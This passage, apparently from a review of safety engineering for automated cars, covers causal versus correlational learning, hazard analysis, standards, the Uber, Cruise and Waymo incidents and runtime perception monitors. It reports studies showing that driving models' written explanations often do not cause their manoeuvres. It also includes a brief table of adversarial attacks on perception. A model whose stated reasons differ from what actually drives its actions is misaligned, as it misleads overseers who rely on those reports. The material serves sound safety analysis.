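In all the unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The result for initiators is easier to achieve than it may appear, because a system that obeys speed limits and traffic lights, and cannot be drunk or distracted, will not repeat the mistakes that start many human crashes. By the 3/*n* rule, 52 cases without a crash are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent in crashes of this kind.

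The responder simulations test the car's reactions more severely, but there are only 39 cases, and each simulation produced a single outcome. Scanlon and colleagues did not vary the reconstructed speeds and positions or model variation in the performance of Waymo's system. If the system's perception missed one vehicle in a thousand, 91 simulations would probably not reveal it.

The sample also contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it leaves out situations that people handle easily but in which an automated car may crash. Scanlon and colleagues therefore caution against reading the results as a complete estimate of the system's effect on safety. Waymo also uses a larger collection of scenarios in which other road users create a conflict and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe it in *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving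 system*.

Simulation can also estimate whether a car would have crashed during a test drive if the safety driver had not taken over. *Waymo public road safety performance data* covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, mostly with a safety driver on board. Waymo simulated what would have happened without each takeover. Of the 47 collisions and minor contacts in the record, 18 happened on the road and 29 only in simulation.

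## Why does it matter that a neural network learns correlations?

Hazard analysis, fault trees and simulation all depend on engineers knowing which circumstances matter, such as a speed that lengthens the braking distance or a power supply that two computers share. Engineers can work out much of this from an ordinary machine's design, but they cannot use a neural network's design to predict which features of an image it will use, because that depends on the training data.

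Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, write that safety engineers are interested in causal explanations of how faults and failures spread, and not in associations. The argument behind this view has five steps:

1. Safety analysis traces causes. Engineers follow the path from a fault or a triggering condition to an accident, and choose measures that interrupt it.
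2. Training adjusts a network until its outputs match the correct outputs in the training data. Any feature of the input that helps to predict those outputs is useful for this, whatever the reason.
3. A feature can predict the correct output without being a cause of it. The two may have a common cause, or the feature may be a consequence of the output.
4. A network can therefore do well on its training data, and on test data from the same source, while relying on a feature that predicts nothing elsewhere.
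5. An analyst who does not know which features the network relies on cannot list in advance the circumstances that will make it fail.

If this is right, a hazard analysis will leave out some triggering conditions, and a failure rate from one set of roads may not hold on another.

Companies share the concern. Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen contributed to SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), which describes how much harder machine learning makes it to guarantee behaviour in circumstances nobody has seen before. One open problem it lists is how to use causal models to decide which objects in a scene are relevant. If a database labels people as pedestrians but does not separate children from adults, a driver assistance system might predict that a child about to run after a ball will watch the traffic before stepping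 into the road.

### Observing, setting and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, illustrate them with a car that drives into a junction on a green light:

| Level | Question about the car |
|---|---|
| Association | What do we usually see when cars drive on? |
| Intervention | What would the car do if the light turned red? |
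| Counterfactual | The car did drive on. Would it have done so if the light had been red? |

Pearl writes an intervention as do(*X* = *x*), meaning that someone sets *X* to the value *x* rather than observing that it has that value. In a causal graph, where arrows lead from causes to effects, the intervention deletes every arrow into *X*, because the usual causes of *X* no longer determine its value.

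Observations alone usually cannot answer a question about an intervention. If a camera misses more objects in poor light, the records show a correlation between misses and poor light, but they would show the same correlation if misses somehow darkened the street. An experiment can show the direction of the effect, because changing the light changes how many objects the camera misses, while changing the number of misses has no effect on the light. When an experiment is impossible, Pearl's do-calculus can sometimes derive its result from observations and a causal graph, but somebody has to justify the graph.

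### What happens when the image gets brighter

Gansch and colleagues use a small example to show how an engineer can mistake a correlation for a cause. A camera-based detector detects objects in sun, rain and snow. The weather affects both how well it detects them and their luminance, meaning how much light comes from them.

| Weather | Share of all objects | Luminance low / medium / high | Missed at low / medium / high luminance |
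|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60% | 5 / 40 / 55% | 4.0 / 3.5 / 4.0% |
| Rain | 30% | 20 / 60 / 20% | 7.5 / 7.0 / 8.0% |
| Snow | 10% | 60 / 30 / 10% | 11.0 / 9.0 / 10.5% |

Overall, the detector misses 5.5 per cent of objects. In each kind of weather, it does best at medium luminance.

Now suppose an engineer looks only at luminance and misses. Most bright objects appear in sunshine: 82.5 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent in rain and 2.5 per cent in snow. The miss rate among bright objects is therefore

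*P*(miss | high) = 0.825 × 4.0% + 0.15 × 8.0% + 0.025 × 10.5% = 4.8%

This is below the overall rate, so the engineer might conclude that brighter images are better. But brightening an image does not improve the weather. If every image had high luminance, sun, rain and snow would still have their usual shares:

*P*(miss | do(high)) = 0.6 × 4.0% + 0.3 × 8.0% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%

The two calculations use the same miss rates for each combination of luminance *l* and weather *w*, but weight them differently:

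*P*(miss | *l*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *l*) × *P*(miss | *l*, *w*)

*P*(miss | do(*l*)) = Σ *P*(*w*) × *P*(miss | *l*, *w*)

| Luminance | Miss rate when engineers observe it | Miss rate when engineers set it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.85% |

High luminance has the lowest miss rate when engineers merely observe it, and the highest when they set it.

Gansch and colleagues then compare two ways of adjusting images before they reach the detector. A correction based on the correlation shifts images towards high brightness and raises the miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent. A correction based on the causal effect lowers the miss rate to 5.39 per cent by darkening 40 per cent of the bright images to medium brightness and brightening 10 per cent of the dark ones.

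The numbers are invented, so the example shows that such a mistake is possible but not how common or serious it is in real systems. The example also assumes that digitally brightening an image affects the detector as lighting the object brightly would, although no processing can restore detail that a dark image never captured. The correct answer also depends on including the weather in both the graph and the data. If dirt on the lens also influenced luminance and detection, and nobody had recorded it, the same formula would give a wrong result without any warning.

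Even knowing these rates perfectly would not answer every counterfactual question. In snow, the detector misses 11 per cent of objects at low luminance and 9 per cent at medium luminance. Suppose it missed a particular object at low luminance, and an investigator asks whether it would have detected that object at medium luminance. The answer is yes for only 2 of every 11 misses if the same objects are difficult at both levels, but could be yes for all 11 if different objects are difficult. To find out, the investigator has to run the detector again on the same scene at medium luminance.

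### Networks that learned the wrong cue

Driving networks made this kind of mistake well before the current generation of models. In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert driver's recorded actions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. This works on recordings, but on the road the light comes on only after the car has braked, so the network never starts to brake.

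In this situation, more information makes the driving worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in the video game Pong by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. With it, the network predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better but scored lower when it played. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues with simulated cars. A network that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but when the networks drove, it averaged 6.5 collisions and the other 3.4.

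Their remedy uses interventions. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then either let it act with different subsets to find which gave the best results, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network received a camera image and the car's speed. In the training data, a car stopped at a red light was nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. After stopping, the car sometimes failed to start again.

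More training data made this worse, because most of the extra data showed the same few behaviours. The network trained on 10 hours of driving did better in most conditions than those trained on 2, 50 or 100 hours. Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town with new weather and no traffic, the share of successful trips rose from 66 to 90 per cent. In dense traffic it rose only from 13 to 24 per cent, and some cars still failed to restart.

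They also trained two networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. One collided more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger. So even an analyst who knew everything about the training data and the network's design could not have predicted which weakness to expect.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions earlier work that blames covariate shift, in which a network's own actions lead it into situations that are rare in the recordings, where it performs badly. The disagreement matters little for a safety argument, because under either explanation good results on recorded driving do not guarantee good driving. The same paper calls the problem a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. Each specific remedy has worked for one form of the problem, but nobody has shown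 that these remedies work for other forms. A more general but expensive remedy is to ask an expert for the right action in the situations the network gets itself into.

Recent end-to-end systems can take a similar shortcut by relying too much on the car's own speed and movement. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) processes this information separately from information about the surroundings before combining the two. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists older remedies, such as randomly withholding the car's past movement during training. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a version of Pearl's adjustment into the network. The network learns a set of typical driving contexts and uses them to correct for common causes, as weather is used in the luminance example. Tang and colleagues report that this made the system more robust to biased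 data and noise. But because the contexts are learned, there is no guarantee that they include the common causes that matter.

### Do driving models act on the reasons they write?

Some newer driving models write a short explanation before they output a path, for example that a pedestrian is entering the crossing and the car will slow down. If the explanation actually caused the manoeuvre, safety analysts could use it to identify what the network relied on. Several groups have tested whether it does by changing the inputs or the explanations and observing the effect on the path.

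In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 real traffic situations. They withheld images, written reasoning or motion data (the car's speed, past positions and route) from some versions, then had each version control a simulated car.

| What the model used | Driving score over 3 seconds | Collisions |
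|---|---|---|
| Images, motion data and written reasoning | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| Images and motion data | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| Motion data only | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Images and written reasoning | 79.2 | 6.6% |

The model without images drove as well as the full version. When Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the full version's reasoning with a contradictory one from another scene, the score fell by only 0.2 points. In another test, they mirrored the car's past movement left to right. The planned path changed sides, but the written reasoning still supported the original direction in every sample they inspected.

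A car without cameras would soon hit something, so the scores also show a weakness in the test. A car's current movement predicts most of what it will do over the next three seconds, and the simulated traffic did not react to the car. The scores still support the worry about correlations, because a developer who looked only at the driving score could not have told the model without cameras from the one with them.

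Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the written reasons of four existing models without changing the models themselves. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase to exclude changes caused by wording alone, then compared the remaining change in the path with the effect of blanking the cameras.

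For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had about 16 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. Changing the text's meaning had only about 3 per cent. A third model, Alpamayo-1.5, responded more to changes in meaning, at 14 to 19 per cent.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models moved in the direction they had announced. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes, even though the meaning of its text had little influence on its path. The agreement probably has a common cause, since the text and the path both depend on the same images and route instructions. They can therefore agree even if neither determines the other. An analyst who concluded from this agreement that the text controlled the car would make the same mistake as the engineer who brightened the images.

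Alpamayo-1.5 moved in the announced direction in 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. The measure is rather crude, because a car that moves slightly left in its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further to the right. But the typical end points when it announced "left" and when it announced "right" were only a centimetre apart.

The explanations do respond to what is visible in the images. When Manalu and colleagues edited out the object that a model had named, the model no longer mentioned it. However, the path did not always match the new explanation.

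Training a model to reason about causes may change its behaviour for reasons its developers did not intend. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five models on accident videos. Each model had to write what would have prevented the accident before choosing whether to stop, slow down or keep its speed. This made most of them more cautious. The model that changed most chose to stop in 46 per cent of the scenes that required it, up from 22 per cent, but kept its speed in only 45 per cent of the scenes where that was right, down from 59 per cent. Hiding an object that had caused the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one, whereas people changed their decisions only when the cause was hidden.

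Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models more than 7,000 questions about which objects in a scene influenced the car and what would happen if something changed. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing. The specialised driving models tended to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects, such as a parked car, as causes. Accuracy on the questions barely correlated with accuracy in predicting the car's path (*r* = −0.1), though with only 13 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

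The weak connection between words and driving may result from training methods rather than a permanent feature of neural networks. Chembu and colleagues compared driving models with the general models they were built from. After training for driving, one model scored 34 percentage points lower on the causal questions, while another scored only 2 points lower. The drop was smallest for models whose developers had rewarded correct answers independently of the path. Most of the models in these studies also have only one to ten billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

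### Does the argument hold?

The argument relies on too sharp a contrast between causes and correlations, because a trained network is itself a causal system. The same image and weights give the same output, apart from any randomness that developers add deliberately. An engineer can also change a single pixel or internal value and calculate the effect, which is a more precise experiment than most physical components allow.

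*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) also fits learned components into the classical chain of fault, error and failure. Limits of the training data or the network's design create an insufficiency, and when certain inputs trigger it, the network produces a wrong output. That error becomes a failure if later checks do not catch it. A causal account of a network's failures is therefore possible, but it is difficult to make it specific enough to predict which inputs will trigger an insufficiency.

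Perception has to rely on correlations, so this is not a defect in itself. A pedestrian causes the pattern of pixels in an image, and any detector has to infer the pedestrian from the pixels. Radar also infers distance from an echo. But the relation between distance and echo time follows from physics, and engineers know fairly well what disturbs it. They have no comparable theory of which pixel patterns a network treats as a pedestrian.

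Defenders of measured failure rates can point out that hardware engineers also work with probabilities and do not explain individual failures, such as a flipped bit in a memory chip. Werling and colleagues treat both a brake failure and the sudden appearance of a pedestrian as random events, and interpret some uncertainty in perception the same way. They found that their statistical methods largely apply whether or not a component uses machine learning, though learned components need extra care to avoid overfitting, or fitting the peculiarities of a data set too closely.

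But Werling and colleagues combine failure rates with their knowledge of how the car's parts fit together. In their track tests, they set the speed and the stopped car's angle themselves, which makes the tests interventions in Pearl's sense. Such tests can show that a circumstance causes late detection without explaining what happens inside the network.

A measured failure rate is most convincing when the test conditions match those in which the car will drive. Burton argues that simple testing would suffice if failures were equally likely for every input, which they are not. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a large random sample of real encounters gives the right average even if failures are concentrated in a few situations. But concentrated failures make the average sensitive to changes in conditions. Suppose a network misses half of all pedestrians with umbrellas but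 no other pedestrians. Where one pedestrian in 500 carries an umbrella, it misses one in 1,000. In a rainier city where one in 50 does, it misses one in 100, and nobody could predict this from the earlier test without thinking of umbrellas.

If engineers know what matters, they can adjust the estimate. In the luminance example, the detector misses 3.8 per cent of objects in sun, 7.3 per cent in rain and 10.35 per cent in snow. If the same car moves to a region with 30 per cent sun, 30 per cent rain and 40 per cent snow, the expected miss rate is

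0.3 × 3.8% + 0.3 × 7.3% + 0.4 × 10.35% = 7.5%

compared with 5.5 per cent before. This calculation assumes that the rate for each kind of weather stays the same in the new region. It may not if the network was using a cue that went along with the weather only in the old one.

An average also does not show how failures are distributed over time. Burton notes that later processing can filter out occasional errors but has more difficulty with consecutive ones. A detector that misses 10 per cent of images may be harmless if it misses every tenth image of each pedestrian, but it is extremely dangerous if it misses every image of every tenth pedestrian.

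Causal knowledge also helps developers choose remedies. Without it, they could still try each change and measure the failure rate again, since trying a change is itself an intervention. In the luminance example, this would show that brightening the images was a mistake, but reliably detecting the difference with separate samples would take more than 300,000 objects for each version. Testing every plausible remedy this way is infeasible for failures that occur once in millions of encounters. A developer who knew only how often Codevilla and colleagues' cars failed to restart might well have collected more driving data, which made the problem worse. Codevilla and colleagues found a more successful remedy by recognising that the network was relying on the car's own speed.

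## What does hazard analysis miss when perception is learned?

HARA rates what the car does, whatever the cause, so a team can list "the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path" as a hazard without knowing how the car detects pedestrians. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that no method they know of can guarantee a complete list of hazards, even for a car that drives only in motorway traffic jams, but this problem predates the use of neural networks in cars.

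The new difficulties arise when engineers look for causes. They have to break each safety goal down into component requirements and find the triggering conditions that could make a component fail to meet them. Both tasks assume that someone can describe what the component should do and how it might go wrong.

### No complete description of a pedestrian

Guidewords such as "no" and "late" describe deviations from an intended function. They work well for a rule such as "brake when the obstacle is closer than the safe distance", because an engineer can work out the correct response for every speed and distance, then check whether the program gives it.

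A pedestrian detector also has a clear goal, such as reporting every pedestrian within 50 metres. But its input is an image with perhaps two million pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, point out that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 assume that requirements are exhaustive. They consider translating a goal like "detect pedestrians" into pixel-level requirements an open problem, because postures and visual conditions vary so much.

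Even when the detector's goal is stated in words, it doesn't cover every case. The detector should presumably report a person lying on the road or pushing a bicycle, but not a life-size photograph of a person on a bus shelter. A team can settle such cases one by one, but only if someone raises them.

In practice, the labelled training images take the place of the missing specification. The network learns to report whatever the annotators marked as a pedestrian. If they never marked people sitting on the kerb, training rewards the network for ignoring them, and its output would be scored as correct in a test that uses labels from the same annotators.

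Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. Werling and colleagues note that a significant share of software faults come from poor or incorrect specifications rather than programming mistakes. But a reviewer can read a written specification and notice that it doesn't mention potholes, whereas gaps in several hundred thousand images are much harder to spot.

### Conditions missing from the experts' list

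Experts can search for triggering conditions more systematically with *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025), which sorts possible sources of trouble into the perceiving car, its environment and the object it is trying to detect. The framework also includes a diagram of how these sources combine. For example, sunlight can saturate the camera image, and the glare can hide another car. Engineers could then build a model that predicts how likely the car is to detect an object in given circumstances.

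Williams proposes this scheme without testing it. It covers factors that people can understand and name, but a network that has learned a shortcut may depend on an image feature that nobody would think to name.

Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, uses recorded data to check and extend the experts' list. The doctoral project, which Bosch supported, studied a neural network that detects cars using four lidar sensors on a test vehicle's roof. The experts first drew a causal graph with three direct causes of missed cars: another object hides the car (occlusion), part of the car is outside the sensors' field of view (truncation), or the road causes reflections.

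The data showed a clear effect only for occlusion. The network missed largely hidden cars much more often than fully visible ones. Reflections made very little difference, and the recordings contained too few truncated cars to draw a conclusion about truncation.

Adee then searched for causes that the graph did not include:

1. A program learns the graph's probabilities from 80 per cent of the data.
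2. In the remaining 20 per cent, it flags scenes that would be very unlikely if the graph were right.
3. Experts look at each flagged scene and suggest what might explain it.
4. The program adds the suggested condition to the graph and repeats the test. If it flags fewer scenes, the condition may belong in the graph.

The program flagged 3.7 per cent of the test scenes on average. For the part of the graph that concerns missed cars, the experts attributed 29 flagged scenes to chance and saw a possible new condition in just over 30. The conditions they suggested included dense traffic, the dimensions of a vehicle and cars loaded on a trailer. Eight times they suspected an error in the labels, which suggests that labels can be an unreliable specification.

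| Proposed change to the graph | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Type of road (motorway or urban) affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation does not affect misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
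| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |

Traffic density became a common cause of occlusion and misses, much as weather affects both luminance and misses in Gansch and colleagues' example. Adee therefore recalculated the effect of occlusion as an intervention.

The search found that the experts had left out dense traffic, a condition they could easily have thought of. The method also depends on experts to explain the flagged scenes and on labels to test their explanations. Vehicle dimensions came up as often as traffic density, 20 times each, but Adee tested only conditions for which labels were available. The comparison of road types used 199,645 data points from motorways and only 863 from urban roads. (Elsewhere, the thesis gives the size of the data set as roughly 20,000 labelled instances.) The method cannot find a condition that never occurs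 in the recordings, such as the pedestrian carrying a mirror.

### Errors that developers cannot fix one by one

ISO 26262 requires developers to resolve every error they identify. This makes sense for a programming mistake, because correcting the faulty line fixes the program for every input that used to trigger the mistake.

Suppose testers show a network images of 100,000 pedestrians and it misses 100. They can add those 100 images to the training data and retrain it. But retraining changes many weights at once, so the new network may miss pedestrians that the old one detected. It will almost certainly miss some of the next 100,000 pedestrians too.

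Pavlitska and colleagues distinguish weaknesses that come from a network's "nurture", such as biased data or poor labels, from those that come from its "nature", such as its lack of causal reasoning. Developers can often correct the first kind with better data or training, but the second is much harder to remove. It may be unclear which kind a given weakness is. A network's sensitivity to tiny changes in an image, for example, may come from poor training or from the way networks separate one class from another.

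BMW's engineers follow this rule for programming mistakes but not for perception errors. They accept late detections as long as the detection distances in their simulation account for them and the resulting risk stays within the budget.

This approach still conflicts with ISO 26262 over redundancy. The standard lets developers divide a demanding requirement between redundant elements, so that two elements developed to ASIL B can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement. But the elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original requirement by itself. A camera channel that sometimes misses an obstacle doesn't meet it, so in the example of the half-blocked lane, all three sensor channels have to keep their original ASIL B rating, even though the two-out-of-three vote prevents a fault in any one channel from affecting the car's response.

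Werling and colleagues think a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact could justify lower ratings for the separate channels. The industry would first have to agree on the assumptions behind such an analysis, perhaps in a revised standard.

### Why an ASIL does not set an error rate

The half-blocked lane's ASIL B rating does not specify that the car may miss at most one such obstacle in two million, because an ASIL sets how rigorous development must be, not an error rate. ISO 26262 also limits the rate of random hardware failures, but it sets no comparable limit for software.

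The ASIL offers even less guidance for neural networks. According to Werling and colleagues, the current ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary its development methods with the integrity level, so the methods are the same for a network that has to meet ASIL D as for one that has to meet ASIL B.

The ASIL can also change while the permitted error rate stays the same. The half-blocked lane occurs once in 50 hours of driving, so a private car that drives 400 hours a year would encounter it eight times a year, which corresponds to exposure class E2. A robotaxi that drives 4,000 hours a year would encounter it 80 times, which corresponds to E3, and the rating would rise from ASIL B to ASIL C. But if both vehicles have the same risk budget per hour of driving, each may fail to react at most once in two million encounters.

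Werling and colleagues trace such inconsistencies to an unstated limit on acceptable risk built into the ASIL table. The limit is the same for every hazard, regardless of how many a system has, whereas a positive risk balance depends on the combined risk from all of them. They suggest that a future standard link each ASIL to a failure probability or rate, as IEC 61508 does for its own levels, and let the acceptable risk be set separately. Developers could then compare a network's measured performance with the number linked to its ASIL.

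### Starting from the network's weaknesses

Pavlitska and colleagues start instead with five known limitations of neural networks and ask what hazards each could cause. They analyse a camera-based perception network in a car at Level 3 or above. They combine HARA with threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a procedure from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 that rates deliberate attacks by their impact and feasibility.

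| Limitation | Hazard | Example of an attack | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The car hits an object that it failed to detect in unfamiliar conditions | Placing an object the network has never seen in front of the car | High |
| Efficiency | Perception is too slow for the car to brake or steer in time | Using flickering lights to slow perception down | Medium |
| Explainability | Developers cannot validate or debug the network, so some of its failures stay hidden | Causing a misclassification that nobody can trace | Medium |
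| Plausibility | An impossible output, such as a false obstacle, causes a wrong manoeuvre | Adding an object that makes no sense in the scene | Medium |
| Robustness | A manipulated input causes a crash or a missed detection | Putting a sticker on a vehicle so that the network sees an empty road | High |

As Patel and colleagues use the terms, a neural network that lacks generalization may react unpredictably to new events, and one that lacks robustness may respond inconsistently to similar inputs. Pavlitska and colleagues consider these two limitations the most critical.

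They are less clear about explainability. They describe the lack of it as "not directly hazardous", yet they list it in their hazard table and give it the worst controllability rating, C3, because the driver would be unaware of the malfunction. But being unable to debug a network is not a vehicle behaviour, and an opaque network that detected every pedestrian would not hurt anyone. The C3 rating fits a hidden failure, such as a missed pedestrian, which another row already covers. Lack of explainability is better treated as a weakness in the evidence, because it makes the causes of every other hazard harder to find.

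The same objection applies to the whole table. A car may hit a pedestrian because its network generalizes poorly or because somebody manipulated the image, but HARA would normally treat this as one hazardous event with two possible causes. Pavlitska and colleagues start from the limitations, which brings causes back into a method that works partly because it leaves them out. A team can use the five limitations as a reminder of where to look for causes, but they are too broad to predict which pedestrians a network will miss.

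The ratings are also hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions about whether a driver can take over. False obstacles receive C2 because a driver might regain control, while manipulated inputs receive C3 because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider group of experts.

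### What went wrong in Tempe, San Francisco and Austin

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 accident report that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore sometimes treated her as stationary and sometimes as moving along the neighbouring lane, and failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

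The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for a second. Uber had built in this delay because of false alarms. The safety driver could have intervened but was looking at her phone.

A HARA could have listed failure to brake for someone crossing the road as a hazard, but not predicted that the system would waver between these particular classes for a woman with a bicycle. Conventional analysis could have found much of what else went wrong. People had designed the software to discard earlier positions and to delay braking, and the NTSB found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. An engineer who asked what would happen to the predicted path when the classification changed could have discovered that the software discarded the earlier positions, even without knowing when such a change would occur.

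A low false negative rate would not have revealed this problem, because the sensors did detect Herzberg. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was some 110 metres away when the radar first detected her. With the deceleration and reaction time from the half-blocked lane example, it could have stopped in less than 40 metres.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which appeared in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The analysis found that the system had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull out of traffic after such an impact. One camera showed the woman's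 legs, but the system did not classify or track them.

"The car moves off when it should stay still" fits one of the six deviations that Graubohm and colleagues use, accelerating when the car should not. But to see how serious this could be, the team would have had to think of a person lying under the car, which is easy to overlook because pulling over normally counts as a safe response. No HARA could have predicted that the system would misread this impact. But a team that asked when pulling over could be dangerous, as STPA prompts engineers to do, might have required the car to stay still after any collision until a human had checked its surroundings. This requirement works however the system misjudges the impact, though a stopped car may block traffic.

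A more recent case concerns Waymo's robotaxis and school buses. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency later asked Waymo about a letter that cited 19 documented incidents in Austin, Texas, and requested that the company stop operating there when pupils usually board and leave their buses.

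Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025. The NTSB, which also began an investigation, put the number of vehicles at 3,067. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect was that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its red lights or folded in its stop arm.

Anyone who knows the traffic rules could have listed this hazard, and it is obviously severe because a child could step out from behind the bus. The cause was harder to establish. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine the causes and whether the software update had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars.

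Although incidents continued, the update may have reduced the rate of violations per encounter, because Waymo's cars may have met more school buses after it and people may have reported violations more often. It is also unclear whether a learned component caused the behaviour. But the case shows that developers can know exactly which behaviour they want to eliminate, change the software, and still see it happen again.

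Waymo has had similar trouble with road closures. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall that followed several incidents of cars driving past ramp closure signs. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

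### Monitoring the car in use

If engineers cannot list every cause before release, they can look for signs of trouble afterwards. Werling and colleagues warn that developers may have overlooked a dangerous scenario, and that known ones may become more or less frequent over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. In their example, a team analyses every emergency manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock, and the manufacturer switches the system off on any stretch of road where such manoeuvres cluster.

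This works only for problems that show up in the car's data. A car that performs an emergency manoeuvre has detected a problem, but if the network fails to detect a pedestrian who jumps back in time, the car may record nothing unusual. Manufacturers therefore also need information from other sensors or from people outside the car, such as the reports that prompted NHTSA's investigation of Waymo.

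Aslam and colleagues propose two monitors that look for perception errors while the car is driving. The function monitor compares the objects reported by several different neural networks. It considers only objects in a zone around the car whose size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. It raises an alarm if the networks disagree about an object's class, distance or size by more than the limits derived from the HARA.

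HARA does not produce such tolerances directly, so engineers have to calculate them. Take the car from the half-blocked lane, which drives at 15 metres per second, brakes at 7 m/s² and keeps a margin of one metre. If a network overestimates the distance to a pedestrian by one metre, the margin absorbs the error. If it overestimates the distance by three metres, the car is two metres short of the space it needs and hits the pedestrian at

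√(2 × 7 × 2) = 5.3 metres per second

or 19 km/h. A team that considers this impact unacceptable has to make the monitor react to a smaller difference. The tolerance then follows from the hazard and the car's brakes, and the team does not need to know why the network misjudged the distance.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. They placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar network did not assign the box to any vehicle class. The monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop.

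With only two networks, there is no majority, so the monitor cannot identify which one is wrong when they disagree. An emergency stop is a sensible response to a box in the road, but needless hard braking is itself a hazard. If both networks miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

The anomaly monitor is meant to detect scenes that differ from the training data. When it finds one, the car should switch to a simpler perception method that groups lidar points and uses fixed rules to classify each group by size and shape. In the test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car stopped. Aslam and colleagues then retrained the perception network on the recording. In the next run, the network recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm.

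The monitor uses neural networks too, so engineers must also ask which anomalies it will miss. Aslam and colleagues give no error rates for either monitor and did not test the switch to the simpler perception method. The second run repeated the situation the network had just learned from, so it is no evidence that the network would recognise someone lying in a different position or under a coat.

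## Can a neural network be given a place in a fault tree?

Before releasing a car, a manufacturer needs an estimate of how often its perception will fail, but monitoring can provide this only after release. A fault tree can provide it earlier if every basic event has a probability. The easiest way to include a neural network is therefore to add a basic event such as "the network misses the pedestrian" and use the miss rate from a test as its probability. The calculation works with any probability, but the result can be badly wrong because engineers developed fault trees for hardware failures, which differ from perception errors.

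### How perception errors differ from broken parts

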